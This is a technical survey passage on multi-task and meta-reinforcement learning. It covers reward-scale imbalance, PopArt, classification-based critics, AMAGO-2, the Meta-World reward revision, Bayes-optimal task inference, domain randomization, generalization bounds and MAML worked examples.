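$$g_1' + g_2' = 3\,g_1 + 1.4\,g_2 = (0.2,\ 1.4)$$

Here PCGrad gives the task with the smaller gradient more than twice the weight of the other. Kurin and colleagues suspect that this weighting evens out differences in the scale of returns, and that a method that needs less computation would do so equally well.

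### Rewards on different scales

Suppose one task has returns of about 1,000 and another has returns of about 10, and the critic's estimate is 10% too low on both. The errors are 100 and 1. Many critics minimise the squared error, so the first task contributes a loss of 10,000 and the second a loss of 1. The gradient with respect to the critic's output is proportional to the error, so it is 100 times larger for the first task. The network can therefore reduce its total loss much more by slightly improving its estimates for the first task than by learning anything about the second.

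Tasks with large returns also move the policy further, because in a basic actor-critic method the size of a policy update is proportional to the return minus the critic's estimate. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) explain in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* that rescaling the rewards by hand before training is not enough, because the scale of returns depends on how large the rewards are, how often they occur and how good the policy already is, which changes throughout training. Two tasks with the same maximum return can have very different returns for a long time if one is easier to learn.

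A common shortcut in Atari games is to clip every reward to between −1 and 1, but this changes the task. If all rewards are positive whole numbers, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores instead of how much, so it has no reason to prefer a 100-point target to a 1-point one. Clipping also doesn't correct for games giving rewards at very different rates.

Unequal gradients can have other causes. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained language models with RL and found that some tasks produced much larger gradients than others. The tasks with larger gradients did not reliably improve more. Differences in reward did not explain the imbalance, so normalizing rewards would presumably not have removed it.

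### Normalizing each task with PopArt

PopArt puts the returns of every task on a common scale. Hessel and colleagues give the critic a separate output for each task and keep a running mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of that task's returns. The critic learns to predict the normalized return

$$\frac{G - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $G$ is the observed return, and the policy update uses the same scale. If the standard deviations in the two tasks above were 500 and 5, errors of 100 and 1 would both become 0.2.

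Changing $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ during training would change the critic's estimates, because the same normalized output would stand for a different return. PopArt therefore adjusts the critic's last layer with each change to keep the estimate the same. Suppose the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 10 and the normalized output is 2, so the estimate is 20. If better play raises the mean to 50 and the standard deviation to 100, PopArt changes the output to −0.3. The estimate is still −0.3 × 100 + 50 = 20.

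Hessel and colleagues tested PopArt on 57 Atari games with IMPALA, a system in which many copies of the games supply experience to one learner. They scored each game so that 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. With clipped rewards, PopArt raised the median score from 59.7% to 110.7%. With the original rewards, the median was 107.0% with PopArt and 0.3% without it, so the ordinary agent had learned almost nothing on the typical game. The imbalance between games was large, with the running mean exceeding 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never passing 15 in Bowling. Giving the ordinary agent a separate critic output for each game, without normalization, made it slightly worse, so the extra outputs don't explain PopArt's gain.

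The policy in these experiments never receives a task label, so it can run without one after training. Training itself needs labels to choose the right output and statistics for each piece of experience. Labelling is easy with 57 known games but harder in meta-RL, where the training set may contain an enormous number of unlabelled tasks, or where nobody has decided which differences count as a new task.

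### Turning value estimates into classification

A critic can become less sensitive to scale, without any labels, if it assigns probabilities to a fixed row of values, called bins, instead of predicting a single number. Its estimate is the average of the bins weighted by those probabilities. Training then becomes a classification problem.

The target return usually falls between two bins, so two-hot classification divides the target probability between them. For a target $y$ between neighbouring bins $b_i$ and $b_{i+1}$, the weights are

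$$p_i = \frac{b_{i+1} - y}{b_{i+1} - b_i}, \qquad p_{i+1} = \frac{y - b_i}{b_{i+1} - b_i}$$

With bins at 10 and 20, a target of 13 becomes a probability of 0.7 on the first bin and 0.3 on the second, since 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13. (The two main papers discussed below print these weights the other way round, which would give 17.) The critic minimises the cross-entropy, which measures how poorly its probabilities match the target's. The gradient for each of the network's raw bin scores is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, so its size can never exceed 1, however large the return.

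Evenly spaced bins would still treat a 10% error differently at 10 and at 1,000. Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024), in *AMAGO-2*, therefore compress the returns first:

$$\text{symlog}(y) = \text{sign}(y)\,\ln(|y| + 1)$$

On this scale, the gap between 10 and 11 is 0.087 and the gap between 1,000 and 1,100 is 0.095. With the usual range of −100,000 to 100,000 and 128 bins, each gap is about half a bin wide. Training a critic with this loss doesn't require identifying the task or knowing how many tasks there are.

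In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) tested a related classification method that spreads the target over about six bins. In multi-task Atari experiments, the method scored 1.8 to 2.1 times as high as regression with squared error. But they attribute the benefit mainly to better handling of noisy and shifting targets, and they found gains on single tasks as well. If a multi-task agent improves with classification, that does not necessarily mean unequal reward scales were lowering its performance.

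### AMAGO-2

Grigsby and colleagues set out to test the scale explanation in meta-RL, without giving the agent any task labels. Their agent uses a Transformer as its memory, which turns the recent observations, actions and rewards into a summary $h_t$. The usual losses for the critic and the policy (also called the actor) are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} = \big(Q(h_t, a_t) - y_t\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}} = -Q(h_t, a), \quad a \sim \pi(h_t)$$

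where $Q$ is the critic's estimate and $y_t$ is the latest reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. Both depend directly on the size of the returns. The replacements are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}}^{\text{ind}} = -\,\text{twohot}(y_t)^{\top} \log Q_B(h_t, a_t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}}^{\text{ind}} = -\,\mathbb{1}\big\{Q(h_t, a_t) > \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}[Q(h_t, a')]\big\}\, \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

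Here $Q_B$ is the critic's list of bin probabilities, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Training with the new actor loss makes an action the agent took in the past more likely if the critic rates it above the current policy's average. Otherwise, the action contributes nothing to the loss. An action that is better by 0.1 counts as much as one that is better by 1,000.

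However, this loss only copies actions already in the replay buffer. The usual actor loss can also push the policy towards untried actions that the critic rates highly, which helps exploration. Grigsby and colleagues accept this limitation and compare all four combinations of old and new losses, with everything else held fixed. To keep the comparison fair, they also normalize the old losses across all tasks together, which controls the overall scale but leaves the differences in scale between tasks.

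The first experiment trained the agent on the 45 training tasks of Meta-World's ML45, with three episodes on each variant. Both new losses helped, the critic loss more than the other. With both, the agent's success rate was more than twice the benchmark's original result for RL², an earlier memory-based meta-RL method, after the same 100 million steps, and 1.4 times the RL² result after 400 million. The agent also differed from RL² in other ways, such as its Transformer and its use of old experience, so the comparison among the four losses is better evidence of the losses' effect. These scores are for the training tasks, not ML45's five held-out tasks.

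The ML45 tasks have similar maximum returns, so Grigsby and colleagues attribute the imbalance to faster progress on the easier tasks. This is plausible, but Farebrother and colleagues' explanation would also fit the result.

Grigsby and colleagues ran a more decisive test on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. They trained agents on five games and measured their scores over two attempts at unseen levels. With the normal rewards, the new losses were only slightly better than the usual ones. The researchers then trained new agents from scratch with rewards multiplied by 100 in Coinrun, the easiest game, and divided by 10 in Climber, where the agent spent the most time. Agents with the usual losses regained most of their Coinrun performance but failed to improve on the other four games. The agent with both new losses was affected much less, though it learned more slowly,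 partly because the wider range of returns roughly doubled the number of bins the critic regularly used.

Multiplying a game's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the game or the best way to play it, so the failure on the other four games must come from how the network learns.

Grigsby and colleagues found a similar result on ten Atari games with unclipped rewards. They chose games that need little difficult exploration and whose human scores differ greatly in size. The new losses did much better than the usual ones on eight of the games. The usual losses did better on the other two, the games where even an untrained agent gets unusually high returns. We would expect this pattern if large returns dominate training.

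By contrast, unequal scales should matter little in POPGym, a collection of memory problems, because its returns all lie between −1 and 1 and its tasks are learned at similar speeds. Grigsby and colleagues trained one agent on 27 of these tasks, giving it an unscored first attempt to identify the task. They normalized the score on the second attempt so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best published specialist. As expected, the old and new losses gave about equal scores, and both beat the benchmark's own PPO agent. The comparison with specialists was demanding because each specialist had 15 million steps on its task, while the generalist had 100 million in total, or about 3.7 million per task. Only about half of the generalist's steps counted towards training on rewards.

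The new losses also performed better on BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions, even though its returns have a narrow range. Uneven progress across tasks may explain this, or classification may just be a better way to train the critic. Grigsby and colleagues attribute only part of the multi-task difficulty to unequal scales.

### How a change of rewards altered the Meta-World rankings

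Meta-World's developers designed its new reward functions (V2) partly to reduce the differences in scale between tasks under the original ones (V1), so the undocumented change is an accidental experiment on reward scale. *Meta-World+* reruns several multi-task methods with both versions. Soft Modularization (SM) learns how to route each task through shared modules, PaCo builds each task's network by combining shared sets of weights, and MOORE mixes the outputs of several expert networks kept distinct from one another. The table gives success rates in percent. The published figures come from a single paper that compared the three methods.

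| Task set and source of the score | SM | PaCo | MOORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT10, published | 71.8 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| MT10, rerun with V1 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 61.4 |
| MT10, rerun with V2 | 84.9 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| MT50, published | 61.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
| MT50, rerun with V1 | 60.6 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
| MT50, rerun with V2 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 65.3 |

In the published MT10 comparison, SM scored far below MOORE and PaCo, but its score came from the V1 rewards and theirs came from V2. When all three use V2, SM scores slightly higher than MOORE and much higher than PaCo. SM also scores highest when all three use V1. The newer methods' apparent improvement over SM on MT10 therefore came largely from the change of rewards.

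The ranking on MT50 is less clear. SM and MOORE score almost the same under either reward version in this table, but *Meta-World+* elsewhere reports 72.0% for MOORE with V2, which would restore its lead. The choice of reward version affects PaCo most, with its scores falling by about 40 points or more on both task sets when V1 replaces V2.

*Meta-World+* could not reproduce the original PCGrad results, probably because the original experiments used an early version of the benchmark that is no longer available. With V1 rewards, PCGrad reached 70.5% on MT10 and 45.8% on MT50, against the published 90% and 70%. It was still among the best methods in the new runs. Its advantage on MT50 was much smaller with V2 rewards than with V1, which fits Kurin and colleagues' suspicion that PCGrad helps partly by evening out differences in scale between tasks.

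Every multi-task method tested did better with V2. The critic's loss was also much lower, so more even rewards seem to make the values easier to learn. A good score on V2 is therefore weak evidence of how a method would handle tasks whose rewards nobody has balanced.

### What would remain with perfect optimization

Suppose the policy receives a task label and its network is large enough to represent the best policy for every task. The label can then act as a switch between those policies, and

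$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i(\pi) \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\pi_i} J_i(\pi_i)$$

where $J_i$ is the expected return on task $i$. In other words, the best generalist is as good as $N$ specialists. Conflicting gradients and unequal reward scales can keep training from reaching this policy, but they don't make it any worse. The losses they cause are due to optimization, and a perfect optimizer would remove them.

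A network can also be too small to represent every specialist policy. It then has to give up return on some tasks even if the optimization is perfect, and the reward scales determine which ones. The success rate of a standard multi-task SAC agent falls as the task set grows from 10 to 50, and *Meta-World+* suggests that a lack of capacity may be the cause. Adding parameters can help with both capacity and optimization problems. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) matched or beat the specialised architectures by enlarging a plain network, especially its critic. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) found that gradient conflicts became rarer as the critic grew.

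Better optimization would not solve the problem of clipped rewards, because clipping changes the objective and the optimizer would only find the best policy for the wrong one. It also would not make up for missing experience when a generalist has trained a tenth as much as a specialist on each task, unless the generalist learns something useful from the other tasks.

Finally, the equation holds only if the policy is given the task label. Without it, even a perfect optimizer could not make the walking robot's first step correct in both the forward and backward tasks.

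## The hidden task, and what it costs to identify it

A policy without a task label has to use some of its experience to find out which task it faces. A specialist trained only on that task doesn't, so it can outscore even a perfectly trained meta-RL policy. The gap depends on how quickly the policy can identify the task from experience and whether its early attempts count towards the score.

### The meta-RL objective

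In meta-RL, a trial is a run of $H$ episodes on one task, drawn at random from the task distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$. Beck and colleagues define the objective as the expected return over such trials, with the option of not counting the first $K$ episodes:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p(\mathcal{M})}\left[\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=K+1}^{H} G(\tau_k)\right]\right]$$

Here $\tau_k$ is the $k$-th episode of the trial, $G(\tau_k)$ is its return, and $\theta$ is everything that training fixes in advance, such as the weights of a network with memory.

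The best behaviour depends on $K$. With some free episodes, Beck and colleagues' robot chef should search the whole kitchen for the best utensils and ingredients before cooking. If every episode counts, it may do better to look around while a pot of water boils and settle for worse utensils. Free episodes also favour riskier exploration because a failed attempt doesn't lower the score, although a real robot may still break.

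### The task as a hidden state

When a policy can't observe everything that matters, researchers model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In meta-RL, the full state is the pair $(\mathcal{M}, s_t)$ of the task and the ordinary state. The policy observes $s_t$, its last action and its last reward, but not $\mathcal{M}$, which stays the same for the whole trial.

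In an ordinary MDP, the current state contains everything relevant to the future, so a policy without memory can be optimal. When the task is hidden, earlier rewards also matter because they carry information about $\mathcal{M}$. The best policy therefore depends on the history of the trial, or on a summary that keeps all the relevant information. One such summary is the belief $b_t$, the probability of each task given the history so far. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) explains that an optimal policy needs only the current state and this belief.

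For the walking robot, the belief is a single number, the probability that today is a forward day, and it starts at 0.5. Suppose the reward signal has the wrong sign one time in five. If the robot steps forward and receives +1, Bayes' rule gives

$$b_1 = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

A second +1 raises the belief to 0.94. With a reliable signal, one step would settle the question.

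Adding the belief to the state turns the problem back into an MDP, called a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its states are pairs $(s_t, b_t)$, and its reward averages the rewards of the possible tasks, weighting each task by its probability under the belief:

$$\bar{R}(s, b, a) = \sum_{\mathcal{M}} b(\mathcal{M})\, R_{\mathcal{M}}(s, a)$$

Here $R_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the reward function of task $\mathcal{M}$. The hidden task's dynamics determine the next state, and Bayes' rule determines the next belief. A policy that maximises the expected return in this MDP is called Bayes-optimal, and it is the best possible policy for the meta-RL objective with $K = 0$.

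At a belief of 0.5, a step in either direction earns zero on average, but its outcome improves later steps. A Bayes-optimal policy takes this benefit into account. It explores only as far as this raises the return within the trial, as *VariBAD* (2019) points out, so a robot chef has no reason to inspect the decorations on the wall. In an example from *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a racing car has to find out how slippery a track is. It does best to drive and brake a few times at the start, even though this slows the first episode.

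Exact Bayes-optimal policies are intractable in all but the simplest problems, so meta-RL algorithms learn approximations.

### Why a generalist cannot beat optimal specialists

Let $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ be the expected score of policy $\pi$ on task $\mathcal{M}$ over a trial. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\left[\max_{\pi} J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right] \;\geq\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{history}}} \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right] \;\geq\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{memoryless}}} \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right]$$

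The left side is the average score of optimal specialists. It is also the best score of any policy that receives both the task label and the history, because such a policy can switch to the right specialist. Policies that receive only the history are a subset of these, since a policy need not use the label. Memoryless policies are a subset of history-dependent policies, since a policy need not use the past. Both inequalities follow because the maximum over a set is at least the maximum over any of its subsets.

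The left inequality is an equality only if one history-dependent policy is optimal on every task that can occur. This can happen, for example, when the first observation reveals the task.

If a generalist beats specialists on the same tasks under the same scoring, and the difference isn't noise, the specialists had not reached their optimum. Perhaps their training was too short or poorly tuned, or practice on other tasks helped the generalist explore. Such a result can be useful to an engineer with a limited budget, but it doesn't show how well a specialist could perform at best. A generalist with memory could also beat a memoryless "specialist" trained on randomized friction, even if that specialist was the best possible memoryless policy. But that specialist trained on many tasks in the formal sense, so it belongs with the generalists on the right side of the inequality.

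### A ten-episode example

Suppose a trial has ten episodes. In each episode the robot chooses a behaviour, scores 1 if it is correct for the current task and 0 otherwise, and then learns the result.

With two equally likely directions, a memoryless policy is right half the time, so its expected score over ten episodes is 5. An adapting policy also has an even chance in the first episode, but the result reveals the direction, so it gets the other nine right. Its expected score is 9.5, compared with 10 for a specialist.

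Suppose there are five equally likely variants, each needing a different behaviour. A memoryless policy then averages 2 successes in ten episodes. Always choosing the same behaviour gives 10 on one variant and 0 on the other four, while choosing at random averages 2 on each, so policies with the same overall average can perform very differently on individual variants. An adapting policy can try the behaviours one by one and keep the one that works. It fails 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 times with equal probability, so it averages two failures and 8 successes.

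| Possible variants | Episodes that count | Memoryless | Adapting | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All ten | 5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 5 | All ten | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | Last six | 1.2 | 6 | 6 |

The gap closes if the first four episodes don't count, because by then the robot has either found the right behaviour or ruled out all the others. The gap is also a smaller share of the score in longer trials. The adapting policy loses two episodes on average, which is 20% of the score in a ten-episode trial and 2% in a 100-episode trial.

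If the robot tries $N$ variants one by one in a long enough trial, it fails in $(N-1)/2$ episodes on average before finding the right one. This number is proportional to $N-1$ because each failure rules out only one variant. If the variants were ordered, such as positions along a line, and the robot could tell from each failure whether to go higher or lower, it could halve the remaining range each time. With 1,000 variants, it would then fail at most nine times, compared with about 500 times on average without this information.

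*Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti and Tamar, 2024) proves a related result for tasks that differ in their dynamics. It assumes that training has already recovered every possible task perfectly, so only identification remains. If the only guarantee is that any two tasks can be told apart by some action in some state, the total reward lost relative to the optimal policy grows at least linearly with the number of tasks in the worst case. It can grow more slowly under stronger assumptions about how easily the tasks can be identified.

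### When domain randomization is enough

Domain randomization also maximises the average return over randomly drawn tasks. If the policy has memory, as in the definition in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), this is the meta-RL objective with one episode per trial, where that episode's return counts towards the objective. The two approaches differ only when the randomized policy has no memory, or when adaptation can continue over several episodes.

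Without memory, the walking robot can only guess. Domain randomization loses nothing if one behaviour is optimal for every variant. Many robotics problems fall between these two cases. Suppose the best torque for a joint varies uniformly over a range of width $w$, and the reward falls with the square of the error. The best single torque is the middle of the range, and the average loss is $w^2/12$. Doubling the range quadruples this loss.

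A similar trade-off appears in practice. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that training over widely different dynamics can make a policy too cautious even on the nominal robot, the one the engineers think they have. It recommends measuring the important dynamics as accurately as is practical and randomizing only what remains uncertain. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three randomization ranges on a walking humanoid. The error in forward speed was 0.201 m/s with a moderate range, 0.265 with a wide one and 0.345 with a narrow one, so too little randomization did more harm here than too much. Results for sideways speed and turning hardly changed.

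Sometimes no memoryless policy of a given kind works at all. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example with a single number $x_t$ that a controller must keep near zero:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t, \qquad a \in \{-1.1,\ 1.1\}$$

Without control, $|x|$ grows by 10% per step in both systems, and when $a = -1.1$, $x$ also changes sign at every step. A memoryless linear controller sets $u_t = k x_t$, so that $x_{t+1} = (a+k)x_t$, and $|x|$ shrinks only if $|a+k| < 1$. This requires $k$ between −2.1 and −0.1 for $a = 1.1$, and between 0.1 and 2.1 for $a = -1.1$, so no single $k$ works for both systems.

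One step of memory solves the problem. With $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$, the behaviour of $x$ depends on the roots of $z^2 - az + 0.21 = 0$, which have magnitudes of about 0.85 and 0.25 in both systems. Both are below 1, so $x$ shrinks, but in the long run by only about 15% per step. A specialist that knows $a$ could set $u_t = -a x_t$ and bring $x$ to zero in one step. A fixed linear rule with memory can therefore beat every memoryless linear rule and still fall well short of a specialist.

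*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* measures how much a memory-based policy loses over a long episode of $T$ steps. It compares the policy that is best on average over the simulators with the optimal policy for the real system, assuming the real system is one of the simulators. If there are finitely many simulators and any two of them differ clearly in how they respond to some action in some state, the loss grows no faster than a power of $\log T$. Without this clear difference, it grows at most like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and no policy can do better in the worst case. In both cases the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer, which is impossible without memory in the worst case.

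The proof constructs a simple policy that tests informative actions, eliminates simulators that don't fit, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. Suppose this policy loses at most $C$ on any of $M$ equally likely simulators. The domain-randomized policy has the best average score, so its average loss is also at most $C$ and its losses add up to at most $MC$. No single loss can be negative, so even on the real system it loses at most $MC$. (When the simulators are too similar to tell apart, the proof uses a different exploring policy in the same role.)

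These guarantees hold only if the robot can get from any state to any other in a bounded time on average. Otherwise the loss can grow in proportion to $T$, for example if the robot falls into a pit while testing the floor and can't get out. If there are infinitely many simulators, enough of them must also behave like the real system.

### When limited training hides the task

A task can be partly hidden even when the observation identifies it completely. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can read a map that clearly marks the otter enclosure, or peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. Ordinary RL teaches the robot to rely on the map, because it can learn to read all the training zoos' maps perfectly. But it may misread the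 map of a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek.

The training zoos are consistent with many rules for reading a new map, so the robot cannot tell which rule is right. Ghosh and colleagues treat each possible rule as a separate MDP, weighted by its probability given the training data $\mathcal{D}$. A test episode is then like drawing one MDP from $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$ without telling the robot which. They call this an epistemic POMDP because the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. If the prior is correct, the expected return at test time equals the return in this POMDP, so the best policy for new situations is again Bayes-optimal.

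This best policy may take actions that are suboptimal in each of the possible MDPs. Peeking, for example, would be suboptimal for a robot that knew how to read the map. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy that is optimal in many of the possible MDPs, but not all, can do poorly on average.

An experiment with pictures of clothing demonstrated the problem. The agent guessed the label of a picture and lost a point for each wrong guess until it got the label right. An agent trained with ordinary RL learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so when it was wrong on a new picture, it repeated the same mistake. Versions that guessed at random after a first mistake, or moved on to the next most likely label, did better on new pictures even though they performed equally well in training.

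A small calculation shows how much memory is worth here. Suppose a new picture is a coat with probability 0.8 and a shirt with probability 0.2. A policy with memory guesses "coat" and then, if necessary, "shirt", and makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. A memoryless policy that always guesses "coat" never finishes in a fifth of cases. If it instead guesses "coat" with probability $q$, the expected number of guesses is

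$$\frac{0.8}{q} + \frac{0.2}{1-q}$$

This is lowest at $q = 2/3$, where it equals 1.8 guesses, 0.8 of them wrong. In general, the best memoryless policy chooses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. Adding randomness to a policy during training is not a reliable substitute, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent should be in each situation.

Ghosh and colleagues approximated the epistemic POMDP with LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from the combination of all four. On four Procgen games with 200 training levels each, LEEP scored higher than PPO on unseen levels in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 levels of the game Maze, PPO's score on unseen levels fell during training until it was worse than that of the random starting policy, whereas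 LEEP's did not. An ensemble without the penalty scored higher than PPO on Maze but lower than LEEP.

### How many training tasks are enough

Meta-RL training finds a policy that adapts well to a finite sample of tasks, but that policy may adapt poorly to a new task, even one from the same distribution.

Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, compare such a policy with the Bayes-optimal one. Their basic bound on the shortfall falls with the square root of the number of training tasks but grows exponentially with the number of steps $T$ in a trial. To show that this growth is unavoidable without further assumptions, they give each task a secret binary number with $T$ digits. The agent's path reveals the digits with high probability, and only the last action affects the score. There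 are $2^T$ such numbers, more than a million for 20 steps. If all are equally likely, a random sample of $2^T$ training tasks still misses about 37% of them, and training on the rest doesn't teach the agent how to act on the missing ones.

Most practical families of tasks have more structure. Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, assume that $d$ numbers describe each task and that the distribution over those numbers is smooth. Their method estimates this distribution from the $n$ training tasks and trains a policy on the estimate. The bound on the shortfall is then proportional to

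$$T\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha + d}}$$

where $\alpha$, at most 1, measures the smoothness. The bound grows only linearly with $T$, but the number of parameters matters a great deal. With $\alpha = 1$ and the logarithm ignored, halving the bound takes 8 times as many tasks when $d = 1$ and 4,096 times as many when $d = 10$. If the tasks vary mainly along a few directions, a version of the bound depends on that smaller number instead.

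Experiments on tasks described by few parameters are encouraging. Rimon and colleagues tested an agent that has to find a goal somewhere on a semicircle, so a single angle describes the task. The best policy walks along the arc until it finds the goal, and goes straight there afterwards. An agent trained on 10 goals failed to generalise to new ones, but one trained on 40 was nearly optimal. With 20 or 30 goals, adding imagined tasks from the estimated distribution helped modestly. *MELD* (2020) found a similar pattern on a reaching problem called Reacher, where training on one task failed completely and the gains diminished beyond about 20 tasks.

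However, training can be intractable even when tasks are similar. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (2021) constructs families of tasks with identical dynamics and only slightly different rewards, where training requires exponentially many simulator queries in the worst case.

The test tasks may also come from a different distribution. Liu (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derives a bound on the resulting drop in return that includes the term

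$$\frac{\sqrt{2\,D(P\,\|\,Q)}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $D(P\|Q)$ measures how far the training distribution $P$ is from the test distribution $Q$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the return can't exceed 100, and a divergence of only 0.02 allows a drop of 20. The real drop may be smaller, but this term doesn't shrink as the number of training tasks grows. Liu's analysis also suggests that adding tasks only weakly related to the target brings limited benefit. This is a particular concern for task sets like Meta-World's, whose tasks differ in kind.

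## How meta-trained policies adapt

A policy that has to identify its task from experience must store information about that task. It can do this by changing its weights, carrying the information in a memory, or maintaining an explicit estimate of the task. Beck and colleagues describe all these methods as two nested loops. The inner loop adapts the policy within one trial. The outer loop trains across many tasks, adjusting the inner loop until it adapts well, and only the inner loop runs at test time.

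### Updating the weights

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a method known as MAML. Its inner loop is ordinary gradient descent, and its outer loop looks for the weights from which gradient descent should start. Let $\theta$ be those initial weights and $L_i$ the loss on task $i$, which in RL is the negative of the expected return. One inner update with step size $\alpha$ gives the adapted weights

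$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

The outer update, with its own step size $\beta$, changes $\theta$ so as to lower the losses after adaptation:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$$

The adapted weights depend on the initial ones, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_i') = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_i(\theta)\big)\, \nabla L_i(\theta_i')$$

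The last factor is the gradient at the adapted weights. The matrix $\nabla^2 L_i$ contains the second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes as the weights move. This matrix appears because changing the starting point also changes the inner step.

#### A worked example with two losses

Suppose the policy has a single weight and each task's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}a(\theta - c)^2$, a parabola with its minimum at $c$. The first task has $a = 1$ and $c = -1$. The second has $a = 4$ and $c = +1$, so its loss is four times as steep.

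Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses. It stops where the slopes cancel, $(\theta + 1) + 4(\theta - 1) = 0$, which gives $\theta = 0.6$. This is close to the optimum of the steep task, whose loss rises faster with error.

With a step size of 0.2, an inner step multiplies the distance to a task's optimum by $1 - 0.2a$. That is 0.8 for the first task and 0.2 for the second, so the steep task recovers most of its distance in one step and the shallow task recovers little. The summed loss after the step is

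$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8)^2(\theta+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4\,(0.2)^2(\theta-1)^2 = 0.32(\theta+1)^2 + 0.08(\theta-1)^2$$

MAML minimises this expression instead, which puts the starting point at $\theta = -0.6$, near the task that adapts slowly.

First-order MAML needs less computation because it leaves out the second derivatives and updates the initial weights with the gradient computed at the adapted weights. Its starting point solves $0.8(\theta+1) + 0.8(\theta-1) = 0$, so it lies at zero, between the other two.

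| Training method | Starting weight | Summed loss before the step | Summed loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.832 |
| First-order MAML | 0 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| MAML | −0.6 | 5.2 | 0.256 |

MAML's loss is 3.25 times that of joint training before the adaptation step, but afterwards joint training's loss is higher by the same factor. Testing both policies before they adapt would therefore rank them in the wrong order for an engineer who plans to let them adapt.

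Leaving out the second derivatives matters here because the two losses curve so differently. It often matters less in real networks. On an image-recognition benchmark with one example per class, Finn and colleagues measured 48.1% accuracy for the first-order version and 48.7% for the full one. The first-order version sped up the network computation by about a third. They suggest that networks of this type are almost linear over short distances, so their second derivatives are close to zero.

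#### MAML in reinforcement learning

The walking robot is a more extreme example, because joint training learns nothing. Suppose the robot steps forward with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$. Its expected reward per step is $2p - 1$ on a forward day and $1 - 2p$ on a backward day. These average to zero for every $\theta$, so the joint gradient is zero everywhere.

After an inner step, though, the starting point matters a lot. The slope of the expected reward is $2p(1-p)$ on a forward day and $-2p(1-p)$ on a backward day. If the robot starts undecided, at $p = 0.5$, one exact gradient step of size 4 moves $\theta$ from 0 to 2 or −2, and the expected reward rises from 0 to 0.76 on either kind of day. If it starts at $p = 0.99$, the slope is only about 0.02 in magnitude, and after the same update on a backward day the robot still earns about −0.98 per step. MAML therefore favours an undecided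 start, which avoids the exploration problem that ordinary fine-tuning can have.

In practice, the algorithm has to estimate its gradients from sampled episodes. The outer loop draws a batch of tasks, runs the initial policy on each for several episodes, and estimates the inner gradient from the rewards. It then runs each adapted policy for fresh episodes and uses those to update the initial weights. Finn and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots, a two-dimensional "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", which had to run at an unknown speed or in an unknown direction. Each inner update used 20 episodes of 200 steps, except when the ant had to choose between forward and backward, which took 40 episodes, or 8,000 steps, before the first weight update.

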